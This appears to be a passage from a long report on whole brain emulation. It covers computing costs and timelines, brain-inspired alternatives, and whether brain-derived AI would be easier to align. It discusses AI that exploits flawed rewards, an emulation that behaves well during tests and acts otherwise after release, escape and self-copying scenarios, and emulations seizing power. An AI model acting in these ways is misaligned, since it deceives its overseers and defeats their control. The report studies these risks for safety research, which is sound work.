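The smaller number can be enough if the program skips idle synapses. A detailed simulation advances in steps of about 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 a second, while a typical cortical neuron fires only a few times a second. Most synapses are therefore idle at nearly every step. Updating them all at every step would require reading about 26 exabytes a second, which would take about 8 million H100s. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, so it is limited by the memory needed to store all the synapses.

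At 20,000 chips and $2 per chip-hour, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The chips alone would use about 14 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a brain.

The emulation could run at perhaps five times human speed, but not ten. Each of the 20,000 chips would handle 4.3 million neurons. Updating them all would take about 13 microseconds per step, assuming 400 operations per neuron and lower-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed to 130 trillion operations a second. To run in real time, the chips must finish each step within 100 microseconds. At five times human speed the limit is 20 microseconds, which leaves a little time for the chips to exchange spikes. At ten times human speed the limit is 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculation alone takes. Even at five times human speed, an hour of thought would cost $8,000,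 or 40 times as much as a professional who charges $200 an hour.

These results depend on how much the model has to store. With 20,000 chips, it has only about ten bytes per synapse. If tracking long-term learning doubles the storage needed, the emulation needs 40,000 chips and costs $80,000 an hour. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 11,000 of them could replace the 40,000 H100s.

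The level of detail matters far more. The roadmap's level 5 would take about 150 million H100s, because Sandberg and Bostrom divided each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, while the newer estimates assume about five. If chemical concentrations also mattered, as in level 6, it would take 150 billion. If simulating the average activity of groups of neurons were enough, it would take only 15.

### The timetable compared with AI in late 2026

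As of December 2026, AI systems can already finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades. The first human emulation is at least twenty years away on Schons's optimistic schedule. Emulation is therefore very unlikely to arrive before other AI of similar ability, as it would have to in order to be the source of advanced AI. An emulation would also struggle to compete, because the 20,000 H100s used to run it could instead run more than a thousand copies of a large language model that needs 16 chips per copy. Emulation could still come first if governments halted other AI development for decades, or if progress stalled for that long.

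AI could help achieve emulation sooner, and it has already sped up neuron tracing. It could also help design experiments and write faster simulators. Schons doubts that these gains will multiply across the whole process, because the speed of much of the work depends on tissue and chemistry. If a project needs ten years of analysis and ten years of laboratory work, making the analysis 100 times faster still leaves more than ten years of work. AI that also designed better microscopes and ran the laboratories could shorten the rest, but it would already be advanced AI, and neurons grown for experiments would still need weeks or months to mature.

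### Copying the cortex's learning algorithm

A less demanding approach than emulation is to copy how the brain learns without copying what any particular brain has learned. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, less than a millionth of what an emulation would need to store for its synapses. Any instructions for learning in the genes must therefore be far more compact than a connectome. The cortex also looks fairly similar across areas, which suggests that one general method may handle vision, language and planning.

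Brain emulation could produce AI that learns from far less data than current models. A child learns to speak after hearing perhaps tens of millions of words, while leading language models train on trillions. The emulation wouldn't have to match the brain exactly, as long as it learned well.

Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded Numenta, has pursued this approach for about two decades. Numenta launched the Thousand Brains Project in 2024 with support from the Gates Foundation. The project aims to build systems that learn about objects by moving sensors over them, as Hawkins thinks cortical columns do. The early demonstrations involved recognising household objects, which is far from general intelligence. Byrnes also thinks someone could work out how the cortex learns.

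The main objection is that a compact algorithm can still be very hard to find. Finding it requires understanding how the brain works as a whole, which emulation would let engineers avoid. Gershman's doubts about inferring principles from brain data therefore apply fully here. The $100 million MICrONS programme attempted this directly and did not produce a new general learning algorithm.

Public funding currently goes mainly to better maps. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year, $150 million programme of 11 projects to develop tools for mapping connections across whole brains. The largest project that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, a $33 million effort led by Harvard to map part of the mouse hippocampus, seems to have lost some or all of its federal support in 2025, although the technical work continued. Better maps could help researchers test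 ideas about learning, but it is almost impossible to predict when a discovery of this kind would come, and it could come long before a human emulation or never.

### Training networks on human recordings

Another plan is to train a network on recordings from people's brains, much as a language model trains on text. This wouldn't require a connectome or a theory of learning. Advocates argue that behaviour reveals only a little of what goes on in a brain. Someone may consider several answers before giving one, and a recording might contain traces of the others. Mineault and colleagues include fine-tuning on brain data among their proposals for safer AI.

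The data are very limited, though. An inventory by Mineault and colleagues, which Zanichelli and colleagues reproduce, found about 100,000 hours of neural recordings in public archives. The most plentiful recordings come from people with epilepsy who have electrodes inside their skulls, and these electrodes mostly pick up the combined activity of many neurons. The archives also hold about 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings, all from animals. A neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for one hour, so recording a whole human brain for an hour would produce 86 billion neuron-hours. The public single-neuron data are therefore equivalent to recording one human brain for about a seventh of a second. Experts told Zanichelli and colleagues that less than 5 per cent of existing data are public, but even 20 times the public single-neuron data would be equivalent to less than three seconds.

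Some neurons carry redundant information, so a network might learn something useful from a small sample. Researchers have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once during brain surgery, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. They found cells in the prefrontal cortex whose activity reflected the meanings of words, and others whose activity reflected the sounds of a word before the person spoke it. But recording 100 neurons for 20 minutes yields only about 33 neuron-hours of data, and surgeons can't extend an operation to collect more.

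Implants that stay in place could increase the amount of brain data available. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and lets paralysed people control a computer. By 2025 its first three users had used it for more than 4,900 hours in total. If the company had kept the signals from every electrode, it would have about 5 million electrode-hours, more than all the neuron-hours in the public archives. The two units aren't equivalent, since an electrode may pick up several neurons or none. The implants also sit in the motor cortex, so a network trained on their signals would learn mostly about intended movements.

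## Would brain-derived AI be easier to align?

Brain emulation will probably arrive too late to be the source of advanced AI. Some researchers would still prefer brain-derived AI because they expect it to share human values and behave predictably. Whether they are right depends on what engineers copy. A faithful emulation of a kind person would probably be kind, at least at first. The types of brain-derived AI that could arrive sooner would inherit much less, and researchers have not yet shown that brain data improve any AI system's goals.

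### The safety argument for copying brains

In a 2024 roadmap, Mineault and colleagues start from the fact that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. People usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without getting killed, work out what others mean from vague instructions, and cooperate. The researchers attribute these abilities partly to constraints that evolution built into the brain, which let people learn from a society and take part in it. If neuroscientists understood those constraints, engineers might be able to build them into machines.

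The argument covers three safety problems that DeepMind researchers set out in 2018: robustness, specification and assurance. A household robot told to clear the dinner table is robust if it can still do it with the lights off. It is well specified if it throws away the leftovers but not the passport next to them. A human helper would get both right without special training. Assurance means the owner can find out why the robot acted as it did. Humans are a poor model for this because they can lie about their reasons.

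Mineault and colleagues summarise three reasons Bostrom gave in 2014 for preferring emulations in particular: people could use empathy to predict what an emulation would do, it would have human motives, and the huge scanning effort would give the world time to prepare. They object that an emulation running much faster than a person could be hard to follow, that human motives include aggression and a desire for power, and that crude early simulations might speed up work on better ones. But they point out that an emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives.

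Byrnes puts the case for emulation more simply in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*: "we kinda know what we're getting". Language models already contain a lot of information about human values, so an emulation's advantage over them would have to come mostly from its motives.

Emulations might also help people align other AI. Emulated researchers could work on the problem, and a review of *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* suggests letting an AI study an emulation to infer what humans value. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, called emulation "not a stable resting point" but thought it might help build safe AI. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organisations that work on AI risk, was more doubtful. At a workshop that Wiley summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019), he said that using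 emulation to keep up with AI was like helping horses compete with cars.

### Four kinds of brain-derived AI

A faithful emulation of a person would reproduce the processes behind that person's motives, so it would have the same motives, including loyalties and grudges. Copies would start out identical and diverge as their experiences differed. Operators could read every variable in an emulation but would understand few of them, so changing an emulation would be riskier than copying it. Nobody knows, for example, which synapses to adjust to make someone more patient without changing anything else. Competition might still push people to try making changes. Tallinn warned of an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that aren't quite human, which could appear if making an emulation less human made it better at something else.

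Engineers could instead build an AI that learns as the brain does and give it rewards modelled on human social instincts. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes this "social-instinct AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) from "controlled AGI", whose designers choose rewards to make it pursue the aims they intend. Human-like rewards would make human-like motives possible but not guarantee them. People share broadly similar inborn drives, and some still become murderers. The AI's upbringing would also differ from any child's. Its motives could drift as it kept learning, and changing its rewards later might not undo what it had learned to want. Its designers could read the reward function they wrote, but the parts the AI learned would be as hard to interpret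 as any large network.

With other rewards, such as a company's profits, the same learning algorithm could produce human-like abilities without the drives that usually restrain people. Such an AI might understand people very well, because it would need to predict them, but not care what happened to them. Its designers could reward it for following instructions, but a capable learner can exploit a flawed reward. An AI that keeps learning could also be harder to align than today's language models in one respect, because passing a test this month would be weaker evidence of how it will behave next month.

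An ordinary network tuned on brain data would still be mostly an ordinary network. Its aims would come from the rest of its training, and representing kindness as a brain does wouldn't make kindness one of them. Copies would stay identical as long as their weights were fixed, but further training could undo the effect of the brain data. Researchers could inspect the network with the tools they already use on other models.

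| Kind of AI | Human motives | Stability when altered or copied | Openness to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful emulation of a person | Yes, including bad ones | Copies start the same and grow apart, and alterations have unpredictable effects | Every variable is readable, but few are understood |
| Brain-like learning with human-like rewards | Possible, depending on the exact rewards and the upbringing | Motives can drift as copies keep learning | The reward is readable, but what the AI has learned is hard to interpret |
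| Brain-like learning with other rewards | No reason to expect them | Motives can drift as copies keep learning | The reward is readable, but what the AI has learned is hard to interpret |
| Ordinary network tuned on brain data | Mostly depend on the rest of its training | Copies stay the same while weights are fixed, but retraining can undo the tuning | Existing tools work, with their usual limits |

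### Which proposals researchers have tested

Researchers have tested only a few of the roadmap's eight proposals in ways that bear on safety, by using interpretability methods from neuroscience on AI models and by training networks on brain recordings. Some other proposals have produced models of animals, but these show only how well a model predicts neurons or behaviour, not whether it would make AI safer. Others are still mainly plans. In one of these, Zador proposes training AI in stages that follow evolution, from controlling a body to abstract thought. Zador hopes this would allow "AI domestication", much as shared brain circuits allowed people to domesticate animals.

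The most thorough tests concern robustness, where brain data have helped somewhat but less than standard adversarial training. Mineault and colleagues explored the method's limits in a simulation, using a robust artificial network as a stand-in for the brain and training a second network to match its internal representations. On small, artificially generated data, the second network classified 62 per cent of adversarial examples correctly, compared with 45 per cent after ordinary training and 68 per cent after adversarial training. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point, which roughly doubling the computing power could also achieve. In a similar test on photographs, the benefit shrank and then vanished as they added noise to the stand-in's activity. This is a serious problem for the method because real brain recordings are very noisy.

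In the test closest to alignment, researchers fine-tuned language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions. Mineault and colleagues report that this had no effect and suggest that the researchers may have had too little data. One null result doesn't rule out that brain-derived AI would be easier to align, but no positive result supports the idea.

It is also unclear why brain scans would be better than asking people what they think. Mineault and colleagues write that brain data would have to reveal something that behaviour can't, or provide information more cheaply. Speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second. In the studies they reviewed, researchers decoded about 7 bits a second from functional MRI and 7 to 13 from electrodes implanted in the brain. An hour of someone explaining their moral judgements could therefore provide more than five times as much information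 as an hour in a scanner, at far lower cost. Tuning vision models on behavioural data, in this case people's judgements of which images are similar, also helped them learn from a few examples and cope with unfamiliar images.

Brain data could still be useful for things people can't or won't report, such as an intention to deceive. To use the data this way, researchers would need scans from people whose intentions they already knew.

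### Errors that act like a drug or an illness

An emulation with small errors might talk sensibly but have different values from the person it copied. Similarly, one form of dementia can make a considerate person callous while their memory is still fairly good. Antidepressants and lack of sleep also change how people respond emotionally, although they leave the brain's wiring largely intact. Modellers would probably use the same rules for all neurons of one type, so a mistake in a rule would affect the whole brain, as a drug does. A mistake in the rules for dopamine neurons, for example, could change how rewarding everything felt.

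Brains tolerate a lot of damage, and some people who lose large amounts of tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak. An emulation with errors might also think and speak, but it may not have kept its values. Operators could restart it from a saved state every few hours, before errors in its learning rules had time to build up, but then it couldn't learn from long experience.

Checking an emulation against the original would be difficult too, because the person would have to die before the scan. A volunteer could answer thousands of questions beforehand, and testers could compare the emulation's answers with the volunteer's. This comparison would catch many errors in what the emulation remembers and believes. It would be a weaker test of how the emulation would behave after a year of unusual experiences, such as meeting its own copies.

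### Trusting a human with great power

Even a perfect emulation would be only as trustworthy as the person it copied. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, so they want to copy only selected features of the brain, such as robust perception and the ability to understand what others are thinking. A faithful emulation can't be selective in this way, because the more closely it copies a person, the more likely it is to have human motives, including the bad ones.

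Power could also change someone who had behaved well. Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote emulation, opened the 2019 workshop by asking what would happen if a bad actor became an emulation and gained power over everyone else. Human dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, but an emulation could fill those jobs with copies of itself.

Copying also removes much of the safety that comes from having several people make a decision. Suppose that any one person has a 10 per cent chance of abusing great power, and that a committee of nine decides by majority vote. If all nine are copies of one person, they will probably all abuse it or all refrain, so the risk is still about 10 per cent. If they are nine different people whose failings are independent, the chance that at least five would abuse it is about 0.09 per cent, or one in 1,100.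 The real difference would be smaller, because different people can give in to the same temptations, but it would still be safer to emulate many people than to make many copies of the best candidate.

Defenders of emulation can reply that nobody has to give an emulation great power. Its operators could limit its speed, its access to other computers and the number of copies, and make it answer to biological humans. These precautions are sensible, but they would also work for other AI. If an emulation needed all of them, there would be much less reason to think it safer than other AI.

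### Emulations are harder to inspect than current models

An emulation would be much easier to study than a living brain, because its operators could record every simulated neuron, repeat any experiment exactly and undo any change. Language models also run on computers, so the relevant comparison is between an emulation and a language model.

The language model would still be easier to study. In 2024 Mineault and colleagues estimated that the largest transformers had at least 100 times fewer weights and computing units than a human brain has synapses and neurons. Interpretability researchers have built most of their recent tools for transformers, and many of these would need major changes to work on a network of spiking neurons with feedback loops. Developers can also retrain a model without some of its data to see where a habit came from, which they can't do with a person's childhood experiences.

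Brains have some advantages, however. Neurons that respond to similar things often sit close together, and Mineault and colleagues cite work suggesting that artificial networks mix features more than brains do. An emulation could also describe its thoughts, and people have a lifetime's practice at judging whether others are sincere. But they often get it wrong, so this would be weak protection against an emulation that wanted to deceive them.

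### Partial progress towards emulation

Some critics accept that a finished human emulation might be safe but still oppose the research that would lead to it. They expect scientists to learn how to copy some parts of the brain long before the whole. AI developers could then use the parts that make a brain capable without those that make a person kind. Capability is also much easier to measure than kindness, so developers would know when they had a more capable system but might not know what was missing from its motives. These critics conclude that partly finished emulation research would produce dangerous AI and that most projects would never be finished.

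The order of discoveries matters. Suppose an emulation has ten parts, and four are enough for a powerful learner, while human motives require all ten. If researchers complete the parts in random order, there is a 40 per cent chance that the last one they finish is among the four, so that the powerful learner and the full emulation become possible at the same time. In the other 60 per cent of cases, someone could build a powerful learner without fully human motives first. Commercial pressure would make this more likely by drawing researchers to the four most useful parts. Researchers could prevent this by finishing the other six first. Byrnes wants a similar order, with the circuits behind social instincts coming before the cortex's learning algorithm.

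Machine learning could make the problem worse. If modellers didn't know how a certain kind of synapse changes over a week, they might put an artificial network in its place and train it until the emulation performed well. That emulation could have a human's abilities but respond to new experiences in ways the original person never would. The more gaps modellers filled this way, the less reason there would be to expect the emulation to have human motives.

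A project could try to avoid leaks by working in secret until the emulation was complete, but it would need to keep its secrets for decades, and staff who left would take their knowledge with them. Researchers could also reveal less about how the brain learns by leaving out long-term learning, but this would make the emulation much less useful.

One reply is that copying a brain doesn't require understanding it. Wiley reports that Koene and Sandberg concluded at the workshop that emulation research may not help AI very much, because it depends mainly on how single neurons work and less on the algorithms they carry out together. Byrnes is less confident about emulation as a whole. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he writes that people worried about AI risk have seen getting emulation before AGI as "desirable but unrealistic", because researchers would probably come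 to understand the brain along the way. He still supports mapping the brain's wiring, which he expects to reveal more about human drives than about how the cortex learns.

The distinction between wiring maps and learning algorithms matters, and MICrONS's failure to yield a new general learning algorithm supports it. But an emulation would also need the rules for how synapses change over hours and days, which are a large part of how the brain learns. Someone with those rules and a map of a small piece of cortex might be able to run a brain-like learner without understanding why it worked. The partial-progress argument is therefore weak against connectomics but much stronger against research on long-term plasticity, and a human emulation that can learn requires both kinds of research.

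Rapid progress in other kinds of AI has made the argument less important in one way. Critics worried that partial emulations would lead to the first powerful AI, but engineers are already building very capable systems without them. A discovery about how the brain learns would now probably speed up an industry that is already moving fast.

### Theft and computer security

An emulation would be a set of files, so a thief could copy a person. The thief might interrogate the copy, force it to work or change its loyalties. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argued that the risks of emulation depend heavily on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if the owners of computers can control who uses them, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if attackers can easily steal computing time, because an attacker could then run an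 army of copies on other people's machines.

Security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that openness would make emulation safer if operators could protect the computers it ran on, but might make it more dangerous if they couldn't. They tentatively favoured open research and free software. That position conflicts with the partial-progress argument, because publishing everything would give AI developers every useful part as soon as it was ready.

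The size of an emulation would at first make it somewhat harder to steal. At 1 to 3 petabytes, copying one over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would take about one to three days, and the thief would then need a data centre to run it. The same connection could copy a 2-terabyte language model in under three minutes. Stealing an emulation would become easier as computers improved or engineers found ways to compress emulations.

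Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They suggested, with less confidence, that scanning brains before fully understanding them might also help by increasing the number of emulations at the start. The argument about slow computers is less reassuring than it was in 2014, because AI companies have since built enormous data centres.

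### Moral limits on testing

Engineers make AI safer by testing it, changing it and deleting versions that fail. A brain emulation might be conscious, so doing the same to it could be a serious wrong. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) illustrate this conflict with an imagined emulation named Emma, which a company builds in 2080 from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The early versions are incoherent, as if dreaming or psychotic. Once Emma can think clearly, the company makes her believe that she has escaped and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. If she chooses badly, the engineers erase her memory, adjust her settings and test her again. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals don't change.

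These steps have a clear safety purpose. If Emma knew she was being tested, she could behave well until her release and then do what she really wanted, so the test might reveal little. But Bradley and Saad count ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives and brainwashes her, watches her thoughts, exploits her work, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political rights. They add that she might also suffer in ways no human can imagine.

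Bradley and Saad argue that the company couldn't make up for harming Emma by giving her pleasure, because doing someone a favour doesn't entitle you to injure them, and happiness for a later version of Emma can't compensate the ones the company deleted. Consent doesn't solve the problem either, because the engineers would have to shape Emma's mind before she could agree to anything, and she couldn't give informed consent to tests that depend on deceiving her. If the company claimed that a less ethical rival would otherwise get there first, every rival could say the same, which would keep the race going.

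The scale of the story is unrealistic for early emulations. Emma lives through about 10 million subjective years in one stage of testing that lasts just under two years. At five times human speed, an emulation would live through about ten years in that time, so the company would need a million copies, each running on thousands of chips. Bradley and Saad offer the story as an illustration, not a forecast, and most of the wrongs they describe could happen to a single copy.

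They also argue that the conflict remains even if Emma probably isn't conscious. They consider it reasonable to give at least a 50 per cent chance that she is conscious and has moral interests. They think it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1 per cent chance that her interests matter as much as a human's. Even at 1 per cent, 10 million subjective years of testing would carry an expected burden equal to 100,000 years of human experience, or more than 1,000 lifetimes.

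The ethical problem would arise before anyone emulated a human, because researchers plan to emulate animals first. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones, because the moral status of emulations is uncertain. By that standard, an experimenter who ran a mouse emulation thousands of times to tune its pain circuits would need a justification similar to that for experimenting on thousands of mice.

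Bradley and Saad's argument also covers advanced successors of today's AI models, so avoiding emulation would not fully avoid the problem. But a faithful emulation would have far more of the features that people associate with consciousness than an ordinary network tuned on brain data. Testers would therefore have stronger reasons to limit what they did to it, and those limits would leave them less sure that it was safe. Bradley and Saad recommend delaying AI systems that merit moral consideration until people have resolved these issues, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible. Such a delay would make emulation even less likely to come before other advanced AI.
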